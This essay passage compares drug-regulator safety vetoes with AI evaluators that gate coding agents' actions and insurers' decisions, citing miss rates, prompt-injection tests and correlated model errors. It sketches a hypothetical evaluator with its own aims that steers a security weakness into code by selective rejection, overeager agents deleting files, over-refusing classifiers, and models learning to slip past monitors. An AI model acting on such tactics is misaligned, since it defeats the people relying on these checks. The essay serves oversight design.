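The Institute preferred to put a safety officer on each team that reviewed a new drug, and to give the two offices "joint authority" over safety actions after approval. Putting safety officers on review teams would help settle part of the dispute. If safety staff recommended fewer withdrawals once they knew as much about a drug's benefits as the reviewers did, their earlier recommendations were probably due partly to not knowing those benefits. Graham's explanation would look stronger if they still recommended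 as many.

The second change is ambiguous because the Institute did not specify whether both offices would have to agree before the FDA acted or either could act alone. If both had to agree, the approving office could still block a warning, and the drug would stay on sale unchanged. If either could act alone, the safety office would gain a veto over further sales. The Institute accepted that, if its proposals failed to restore public trust, Congress might have to impose larger structural changes.

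Congress did not create the separate centre, but in September 2007 it passed a law that gave the FDA new powers to require label changes, studies of drugs already on sale, and legally binding plans to manage risks (Arnold & Porter's *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007* (2007)). Such a plan may, for example, require patient monitoring. The FDA can impose one only if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007* (2007). Before this law, the FDA mostly had to negotiate. GAO cited an estimate that the completion rate for post-approval studies, including those companies had volunteered to do, was 24% for 1991 to 2003.

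These powers strengthened the FDA in dealing with companies but did little for the safety office in dealing with the approving office. Two years later, GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) found that the FDA had transferred only one responsibility to the safety office, and it concerned drugs not yet on the market. Most of the safety staff GAO interviewed said the approving office's view still carried more weight.

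### How long withdrawals take

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched the world literature for drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. For 72% of the drugs, the evidence supporting withdrawal was case reports. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

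Some of the six years was unavoidable. The researchers started from withdrawn drugs and looked back for the first report, which at the time was one of many reports about many drugs, most of them still on sale today. A regulator who withdrew every drug at the first report would remove many useful ones. Because the study includes only withdrawn drugs, it leaves out dangerous ones still on sale and may understate how long harm can continue. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong.

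In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products approved in that decade for a median of 11.7 years. They found 123 later safety actions affecting 71 of the products (32%): 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

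This design gives a rate of FDA actions rather than of harm to patients. A drug with no later action may be safe, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Safety actions were more common for products that the FDA had approved close to its deadline. This could be because reviewers rushed, or because doubtful drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to be approved near the deadline.

Counting withdrawals alone says even less. The Institute of Medicine noted that they are very rare and reveal nothing about the drugs that remain.

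### Elevidys

In 2025, the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop selling Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the company refused. Duchenne is a fatal disease that gradually takes away boys' ability to walk. The FDA first approved Elevidys in 2023 for children aged four and five. It widened the approval in 2024, when Peter Marks, then head of the agency's biologics centre, overruled his reviewers.

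By June 2025, two patients who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys. Sarepta stopped shipping it for such patients. The company then disclosed a third death, in a trial of a different gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, that used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body. On 18 July, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold. It also announced that it had asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and that Sarepta had refused. The company replied that it saw no new safety signal in patients who could walk and would continue supplying them.

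On the same day, the FDA ordered the trials to stop but only requested a stop to sales. Its rules allow it to suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it would have had to defend that finding against the company. A request could take effect at once if Sarepta agreed. On 21 July, Sarepta said it would pause all shipments from the close of business the next day while it answered the FDA's questions.

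The FDA was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. On 28 July, it said the treatment had not caused his death and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, which Sarepta did. In November, the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure and limited the approval to patients aged four and over who could walk.

The final label limited treatment to roughly the same patients as Sarepta had in June, but that does not make the July request a mistake. The FDA did not yet know why the boy in Brazil had died, and the full pause lasted less than a week, while the disease progresses over years. A pause of many months would have been harder to justify, because some boys would have lost the ability to walk while they waited, and with it their chance of treatment. The FDA's leaders may have found it easier to ask for a stop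 because Marks, who had widened the approval, had left that spring.

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, people taking it could stop the next day. Elevidys is a single, irreversible infusion, so stopping shipments could protect only the boys who had not yet received it.

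## What AI reviewers may block or approve today

The FDA took ten days to decide whether boys who could walk should keep receiving Elevidys. A programmer who works with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs software largely on its own, may have to decide whether to allow dozens or even hundreds of the agent's commands a day. Companies have begun to hand those decisions to other AI systems. They also use AI systems to review finished code, although a person usually makes the final decision in those reviews.

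### Comments and approvals

Programmers on a shared project usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that others can read before somebody merges it into the main program. Many projects allow the merge only after a reviewer approves it.

Anthropic released Code Review, an AI reviewer for pull requests, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and post the rest as comments. Code Review does not approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call", and it does not block them either. GitHub, where many programmers store and merge their code, shows the result of each automated check beside the pull request. Anthropic has set Code Review's result to always be "neutral", even when the review finds a serious bug or fails to finish. Code Review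 can therefore only advise, like an outside expert whom a review board invites but does not let vote.

Advice alone can stop a bad change. Code Review once warned an engineer at Anthropic that a one-line change would break the login system of a live service, and the team fixed it before merging. The engineer said they would not have caught it. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Neither figure measures the share of bugs that Code Review misses, and engineers may ignore wrong comments without marking them.

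Until September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, also only commented on pull requests. Since then, administrators have been able to let it approve them, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains. The feature is in public preview and off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere, and a project's administrators can limit it to particular files. If somebody changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

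GitHub did not announce a matching power to block. With approvals switched on, Copilot is like the single reviewer on a review board's fast track, who can approve a low-risk study but not disapprove it.

How much this matters depends on how many approvals the project requires. If it requires two, somebody besides Copilot must still approve the change. If it requires only one, Copilot's approval can replace a person's, and an author whose colleague has not approved a change can turn to Copilot instead. More bad changes can then get through, as in a polyarchy.

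Administrators can reserve some decisions for people. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files. For example, changes to the login code might need two reviews from the security team.

### Turning a comment into a veto

A person who reviews code on GitHub can approve it, comment on it or request changes. In a project that requires reviews, the reviewer can both approve and block a merge, because a request for changes blocks it until the same reviewer approves, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Owners and administrators can still merge if that reviewer has left or is unavailable.

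An AI reviewer gets a one-sided veto if the project requires both a pass from the AI's check and a person's approval before merging. A team can set this up with Anthropic's Code Review because the team's own automated checks can read how many findings of each severity it reported. If the team's check fails whenever there is at least one important finding, a colleague's approval is not enough to merge a change with such a finding, and a change with no findings still needs a colleague's approval. As long as colleagues review as carefully as before, the check cannot let more bad changes through.

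The team has to decide which findings should block a merge. At Anthropic, Code Review finds something in 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average. If every finding blocked, most large changes would be held up at least once, often over something trivial.

The team also has to decide what happens when no result arrives. Some reviews fail or time out, and Anthropic's system skips reviews once an organization has spent its monthly budget for them. If the team's check treats a missing result as a pass, only the colleague's approval protects those changes. If it treats a missing result as a failure, a spent budget blocks every merge until somebody adds money. That could be dangerous when the change is an urgent security repair, so a team that chooses the stricter default needs someone who can override it.

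### OpenAI's Auto-review

It is harder to have people review an agent's commands, because the agent has to stop and wait for each answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local programs, but not use the internet. It needs approval to do anything else.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which lets a second AI agent give that approval instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users found the constant requests frustrating. Some turned off the sandbox, some wrote rules that permitted almost any program, and some approved commands they did not understand. The German machinists had much the same reasons for bypassing guards that slowed them down.

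Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works without review while it stays in the sandbox. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contact a website, it sends the reviewer a request. The reviewer gets the exact action and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages and the results of earlier commands but not Codex's private reasoning. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. Approved actions run, but after a denial Codex must find a materially safer way to do the job or stop and ask the user.

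The OpenAI team illustrated this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user had to answer three questions instead of 720. The snapshot does not show whether the seven denied actions were dangerous or the 713 approved ones safe.

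Under Auto-review, an action needs only the reviewer's approval, so the reviewer has more than a one-sided veto. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the same actions need approval as before, but from a different reviewer.

Codex also ends its current turn of work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Without this limit, an agent could keep submitting variations of a harmful action until the reviewer approved one.

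A user who thinks a denial by Auto-review was wrong can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account when it checks the retry, but it can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar arrangement called auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least in a terminal or the VS Code editor, though users and employers can choose a different mode. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations Anthropic has set up to meet US health privacy rules.

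Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or employer has written, which can forbid an action or require a person to approve it. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, since people can inspect the edits later. Nearly every other action goes to a second AI model, the classifier, which decides whether to block it.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They also left out the results of commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this material, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of the job it wants to cancel.

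In manual mode, an unanswered prompt stops the agent. In auto mode, the agent carries on unless the classifier blocks it, so the user's silence counts as assent, as the FDA's does once its 30 days have run out. But if the classifier or the server that runs it gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. An action sent to the classifier can therefore proceed only if the classifier decides not to block it. That decision works as an approval, because usually nobody else has to agree. The arrangement resembles the imaginary university that abolished its review board and relied on the dean's objections, except that the classifier, unlike the dean, has to review every case sent to it.

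The user can lift most blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic does not count a vague request as consent, so asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. The user cannot lift other blocks, such as those under the built-in rule against sending private data outside. A user who wants such an action has to handle it outside auto mode and take personal responsibility for it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

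The table compares these arrangements on the three questions that distinguished the dean from the review board.

| Reviewer | If it gives no answer | Who else must approve | Who can lift a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review, or Copilot with approvals off | The merge can go ahead | Whoever the project requires | There is no refusal to lift |
| Copilot with approvals on | Somebody else can approve instead | Nobody, if the project requires only one approval | There is no refusal to lift |
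| AI check that a project requires as well as a person's approval | The team decides in advance | A person | The author, by fixing the code, or whoever controls the project's rules |
| Auto-review | The action has no approval | Nobody | The user can ask for one retry, which the reviewer can refuse |
| Auto mode | Claude Code denies the action | Nobody, unless a rule requires a person | The user, for most blocks |

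Only the third row describes a one-sided veto, and a team has to build that arrangement for itself.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Most of the dangerous actions in the companies' tests are what both companies call "overeager", meaning that the agent tries to do what the user asked but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by deleting files that seem to be in the way.

The OpenAI team wrote artificial examples of this, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of them. It denied 99.3% of artificial attacks in which instructions hidden in a web page or file were meant to make the agent run hostile code or send data out. It denied 90.2% of a wider set of attacks, including deletion and tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the actions it let through were not serious.

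Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on real actions. The fast first stage errs towards blocking, and the slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. Because an action goes ahead if either stage passes it, adding the second stage could only reduce false vetoes and let more overeager actions through. It removed about 95% of the false vetoes but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through.

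With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The engineers also measured the rate with an older model than the classifier's current default. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. They wrote that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

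Most human review is probably not careful, however. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and paid 1,053 testers to take part in an experiment on how well people review them. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

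The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands were hard for both and that their mistakes were not independent.

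The testers had no work of their own at risk, so they may have clicked "approve" more readily than they would at their jobs. The comparison also leaves out false vetoes, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

A study of real use had a similar result. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode may not account for the whole difference, because an AI model graded the harm and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

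These are all the companies' own figures, from different test sets, so they cannot be used to rank the two reviewers. Auto-review's 90.3% on artificial cases may be better or worse than the classifier's 83% on real cases, which came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later.

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run the same 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on its own agents and OpenAI's. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the difference came from the agents. Auto-review seems to have helped, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and that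 version might do better.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that the company's reviewer does not guarantee security, and that people and AI systems testing it had found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox and never sees what happens inside. They recommend other kinds of monitoring to catch such a model.

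### A veto for every verifier

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) proposes a system for mobile phone networks in which several AI verifiers each have a veto. An AI planner might suggest switching off a transmitter at night to save electricity. A separate program, the executor, first checks things like whether the planner's information is recent and whether someone could reverse the change. It can release a low-risk change at once but sends others to the verifiers, one of which might check whether the network could still carry the traffic.

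A change requires the verifiers' joint consent, so every vote the executor receives must be an approval. The executor rejects the change if any verifier vetoes it or if the evidence arrives late or incomplete. If nobody vetoes it but some verifiers do not approve, the question goes to a person.

Even after a unanimous vote, the executor requires the estimated risk to be low enough and checks just before release that nobody has altered the relevant settings since the vote. Two changes can each be safe alone but harmful together, such as switching off two neighbouring transmitters.

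A rejected planner receives a reason it can act on. It may retry a limited number of times, and only if something relevant has changed. In one test on a simulated radio network, a scripted controller could immediately resend a command that the system had refused because the settings had changed. The share of commands that arrived on time rose from 77.3% to 89.9%. Resending helped here because the refusals were about outdated information, which a new request could correct.

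The tests do not show whether AI verifiers would use their vetoes well, because Liu and colleagues simulated the votes. The researchers also assumed that no planner or verifier acts maliciously. The harm from a false veto depends on the proposal. Refusing to switch off a transmitter wastes some electricity, but refusing to reserve capacity for an overloaded service could leave its users without a connection.

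## The case for giving AI evaluators only a veto

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the outputs or proposed actions of another AI system or of a person. Coding products mostly let theirs advise or approve. The argument for giving an evaluator only a veto instead rests on five premises:

1. A rejected output leaves a safe state.
2. A veto can only remove outputs, never add any.
3. Somebody else still judges whatever the evaluator does not reject.
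4. The evaluator cannot gain anything by choosing what to reject.
5. Somebody can lift wrong rejections without making the veto useless.

If all five hold, a bad evaluator can waste good outputs but cannot release a harmful one that a person would have stopped.

### A thousand replies

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 replies to a company's customers, and 20 of them would do harm, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. A person who reads them all catches 60% of the harmful ones and, to keep the sums simple, never rejects a good one. An AI evaluator catches 80% of the harmful replies but wrongly rejects 2% of the 980 good ones, or about 20.

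| Who checks the replies | Harmful replies sent | Good replies lost |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 8 | 0 |
| The evaluator alone | 4 | 20 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 1.6 | 20 |
| Both, but the person catches only 10% of the harmful replies that reach them | 3.6 | 20 |
| Both, but the person approves everything | 4 | 20 |

If the person stays attentive and makes mistakes independently of the evaluator, the evaluator's veto stops 6.4 more harmful replies than the person would alone, but it also blocks 20 good ones. The veto is worthwhile if a harmful reply does more than about three times as much harm as a good one does good. If the person catches only 10% of the harmful replies that reach them, the harm has to be about four and a half times the good.

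The result in the last row is the same as if the evaluator had approved the replies by itself. Denying the evaluator the power to approve replies therefore protects customers only if the person catches some of the four harmful replies it missed. To find them, the person has to read the 964 replies that the evaluator passed. A person who catches 60% of the harmful replies reads about 400 replies for each one caught, and a person who catches 10% reads about 2,400.

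### When a rejection is not safe

Rejecting a change to a program usually leaves the old version running. But a patient who needs treatment is not safe while waiting for it, just as the A320 at Warsaw was not safe while its spoilers stayed locked. Two sets of health insurance rules therefore restrict the power to refuse rather than the power to approve.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) concerns prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. An insurer's staff may approve a request, but only a physician or another competent health professional may deny or change it on grounds of medical necessity. The law firm Proskauer quotes the bill's rule that AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on those grounds. The rule does not mention approving care, but another clause allows only a clinician to determine medical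 necessity, so the law might still bar software from approving some requests.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, began a similar arrangement in six states in January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for services such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The software can approve but not refuse, like the fast-track reviewer on a research review board. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

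Similar reasoning supports the reverse arrangement, because a party that can only approve cannot add wrongful refusals. Somebody who worries more about untreated patients than about wasted money should give the software only the power to approve. But wrongful approvals can also harm patients, and CMS chose these services partly because they can cause pain, bleeding or infection in patients who do not need them.

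Some evidence suggests that refusals and delays hurt people. Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers* cites a Commonwealth Fund survey in which about one in five privately insured adults said an insurer had refused to cover care for them or a relative in the past year. Of these, 28% said the refusal had made a health problem worse. These answers are self-reported, and the survey was not specifically about AI.

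The evidence on WISeR is mixed. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that government records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. She works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued to obtain the records. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports on CMS's letters to the companies in the first three months and notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But 16 hospitals in Washington state reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

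On 6 February, the company handling New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the limit for a first decision was three. Allowing only clinicians to refuse requests does not help patients who have received no answer. CMS says WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, but GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* concluded that the new reviews substantially affect the rights of providers and patients because they could change decisions on claims.

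These cases limit the premise but do not refute it. Before giving an evaluator a veto, a company should consider how a rejection would affect whoever is waiting for the output. A marketing email can wait a week, but someone who thinks they have taken an overdose needs a reply immediately. If the evaluator rejects that reply, the system should bring in a person at once and send a standard reply with an emergency number in the meantime.

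### New outputs after a rejection

When a dean blocks a drug trial, no new trial replaces it, but an AI system can replace a vetoed output within seconds. None of these replacements would have existed without the veto. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, the agent found another way to continue after four of the seven denials. These alternatives were supposed to be safer, but repeated submission also gives a harmful output more chances to get through.

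Training can make this worse. If a developer trains the system on the evaluator's verdicts, the system may learn which harmful replies pass instead of learning to avoid harm. Suppose the evaluator then catches only 20% of the 20 harmful replies, so 16 reach the person. An attentive person who still catches 60% of those lets 6.4 through, slightly fewer than the 8 that would get through without the evaluator. But a person who relies on the evaluator and catches only 10% lets 14.4 through. In that case, adding the veto has made customers less safe, even though the evaluator never approved anything.

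The second premise still holds for any fixed set of outputs. To keep the set roughly fixed, the developer can limit retries and show later reviewers what the evaluator rejected earlier. The developer can also keep a second evaluator whose verdicts are never shown to the system or used in its training. If the second evaluator starts to reject far more of what the first one passes, the system has probably learned to get around the first.

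### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If the dean doesn't object to a trial, little harm is done because the review board still has to approve it. A company that wants the same protection when its AI evaluator doesn't object needs an approver who notices different problems than the evaluator does. Another AI model would be the cheapest approver.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different language models are from one another. They compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and how 71 models answered another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

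A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake as correct. Suppose a judge passes an answer only if it matches its own, and would get half of the questions the model gets wrong wrong too. If, when both are wrong, their answers match a third of the time, as they would by chance, the judge passes 17% of the model's wrong answers. If they match 60% of the time, it passes 30%.

Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. With accuracy and other features held constant, two models from the same company matched more often than two from different companies, by 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 points in the smaller. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got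 wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they are actually both right or both wrong on 90%, the excess is 8 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.44 in the simplest form of the measure. Both models are then wrong on 5% of questions instead of 1%, so a second check would miss five times as many errors as independence implies. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

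Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. But both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are a different task from spotting harmful replies, and newer models have long surpassed the ones tested. If similarity has kept rising with ability, today's models share even more mistakes, but neither study can confirm that.

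A person should miss different things than a model does, but some outputs are hard for both. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers blocked 13.6% of all commands but only 5% of those that the AI classifier missed. If the person checking customer replies did worse by the same proportion on replies that the evaluator missed, they would catch about 22% of the harmful ones instead of 60%. About 3.1 harmful replies would then go out instead of 1.6. At worst, the person would miss every harmful reply that the evaluator missed, and four would go out even if the person read every word.

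The evaluator also makes the person's job duller. One in 50 replies is harmful before screening, but only one in 241 of those the evaluator passes is harmful. A person who reads 200 harmless replies in a row may reasonably expect the next to be harmless too.

The company can measure how much the person still catches by slipping known harmful replies, of kinds the evaluator tends to pass, into the person's queue. If the person catches 10 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and the company knows that its second check adds very little. The company can also send the person some replies the evaluator has not yet seen, so that a reply's presence in the queue no longer means the evaluator has passed it.

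### An evaluator that gains from rejecting

The companies that review requests under Medicare's WISeR model gain from refusals, whereas a hospital's radiation safety officer gains nothing by closing one treatment room instead of another. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the companies can earn a payment for each qualifying refusal, based on Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that the companies keep up to 25% of the savings and that CMS's own actuary warned they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

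To offset this incentive, CMS audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate ones, and pays only once per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. It also takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. Earlier experience still gives some reason for concern. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Medicare audits by contractors paid contingency fees once caused denials that led to a large backlog of appeals.

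Training can bias an AI evaluator toward rejection. If its developers reward it for every harmful output it rejects and never penalize a wrong rejection, it will learn to reject too much. That wastes good outputs without letting harmful ones through. Worse, an evaluator with aims of its own could use its veto to select the output it prefers by rejecting all the others, as a provost could select a candidate by refusing the rest.

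Suppose such an evaluator is trying to get a particular security weakness into a program, and the weakness appears by accident in 1% of the versions that a coding model writes. If the evaluator can reject versions without limit, it can get the weakness without writing any code, by rejecting every version that lacks it. This will take 100 versions on average. A person still has to approve the chosen version, but may not notice a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake.

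Limiting rejections helps a lot when the weakness is rare. If 1% of versions have the weakness and the evaluator may reject at most three versions of any one program, it can raise the chance that the final version has the weakness only to 3.9%. But if 10% of versions have it, the evaluator can raise that chance to 34%.

An evaluator can also be biased without any hidden plan. Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model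 51%. If several models submit drafts for one task, an evaluator with this bias would tend to reject drafts from models similar to itself less often.

The safest design has the evaluator judge each output against a fixed standard, without seeing the alternatives. Monitoring its rejection rate would also expose crude steering, because an evaluator that normally rejects 3.6% of outputs cannot reject 99 versions of a program unnoticed. An evaluator that steered only a few important programs would be much harder to catch, because somebody would have to read a sample of the rejected versions and check whether they were worse than the ones that passed.

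### Lifting a wrong rejection

The evaluator in the example rejects 36 replies, and about 20 of those rejections are wrong. The company needs a way to send the good replies without also sending the 16 harmful ones, just as the Philadelphia drug alert had a quick exception for some good cases.

The effect of a veto depends on who can lift the rejections. Suppose the person who approves replies can also lift any rejection, and is no better at spotting harm in rejected replies than in others. That person will release 6.4 of the 16 harmful replies the evaluator rejected and 1.6 of those it missed. The total is 8, the same number the person would have let through without the evaluator. The evaluator still formally has a veto, but in practice it only gives advice that the person ignores.

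Now suppose a specialist with more time reads the 36 rejections, restores all the good replies, and mistakenly restores 10% of the harmful ones. The restored replies then go to the usual person for approval. If that person again catches 60% of the harmful ones, the company recovers 20 good replies and sends out only about 0.6 more harmful ones. This is worthwhile unless a harmful reply does more than 30 times as much harm as a good one does good. The specialist can also give each of the 36 replies far more attention than anyone could give each of 1,000.

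But people may not appeal even when they can. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), the legislator who wrote California's bill cited figures showing that insurers denied over 49 million claims in 2021 and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Many of the denials may have been correct, but so few appeals cannot have reversed many of the wrong ones. If Medicare patients appeal as rarely, the WISeR companies will seldom have to return a payment.

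Doctors in WISeR can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A formal appeal is harder because, as DLA Piper points out, the doctor must first provide the service and submit a claim without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Common Dreams cites an American Medical Association survey in which only 16% of physicians who had taken part in such discussions between clinicians said the other clinician was often or always qualified.

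Appeals would work even less well for many AI outputs. A patient usually learns about a refusal, but a customer does not know that the evaluator rejected a good reply, so has no reason to complain. The company therefore has to review rejections itself. If there are too many to read, it can read a random sample and use the results to correct the evaluator.

### A model in which the veto always works

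All these results depend on how often the people and the evaluator catch harm. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities, funders and similar bodies should be able to block the military use of AI research, but it does not address how often they would catch harm. People, not AI evaluators, would hold these vetoes, but the proposal depends on a similar claim that the power to refuse prevents harm.

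Their paper includes what they call a toy model, in which the share of harm that an institution prevents is D × ρ × r, with each factor between 0 and 1. D is how thoroughly the institution documents the risks, ρ is how far anyone can enforce responsibility for them, and r is how much restraint the institution shows.

Without a veto, ρ shrinks as more parties share responsibility. It equals αⁿ⁻¹/n, where n is the number of parties and α reflects how well they coordinate. With the paper's default values of six parties and α = 0.95, ρ is 0.13. Competition also discourages restraint, because an institution that turns down military money loses ground to others, and r settles at 0.15 under the default values. Even an institution that documents every risk therefore prevents only 2% of the harm.

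To model a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set ρ to 1 and r to whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.8, the institution prevents 80% of the harm. The jump from 2% to 80% follows directly from assuming that the veto is effective. If ρ were 0.1, because the veto holders nearly always gave in to pressure, the institution would prevent 8%. The harm formula also has no term for useful research that a mistaken veto would stop.

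The three precedents Sahoo and colleagues cite are not one-sided vetoes either. Research review boards approve studies as well as block them, and export controls require a government licence, which is an approval. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse to certify that a country is complying with its nuclear commitments, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot impose sanctions itself. They also want veto holders to direct resources towards peaceful research, which Montesquieu would have called a power to resolve.

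The practical proposals are more useful than the model. Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to define in advance what can trigger a veto, allow appeals, and protect people from retaliation for refusing. They also warn that hostile interests might gain control of the veto, and ask for studies of real veto decisions. Protection from retaliation matters for AI evaluators too. If a team can retrain or replace the evaluator that rejects its outputs, it can keep doing so until the evaluator rejects very little.

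### Four grants of authority

A company could let the evaluator in the example give advice, veto replies, approve some of them, or approve them all.

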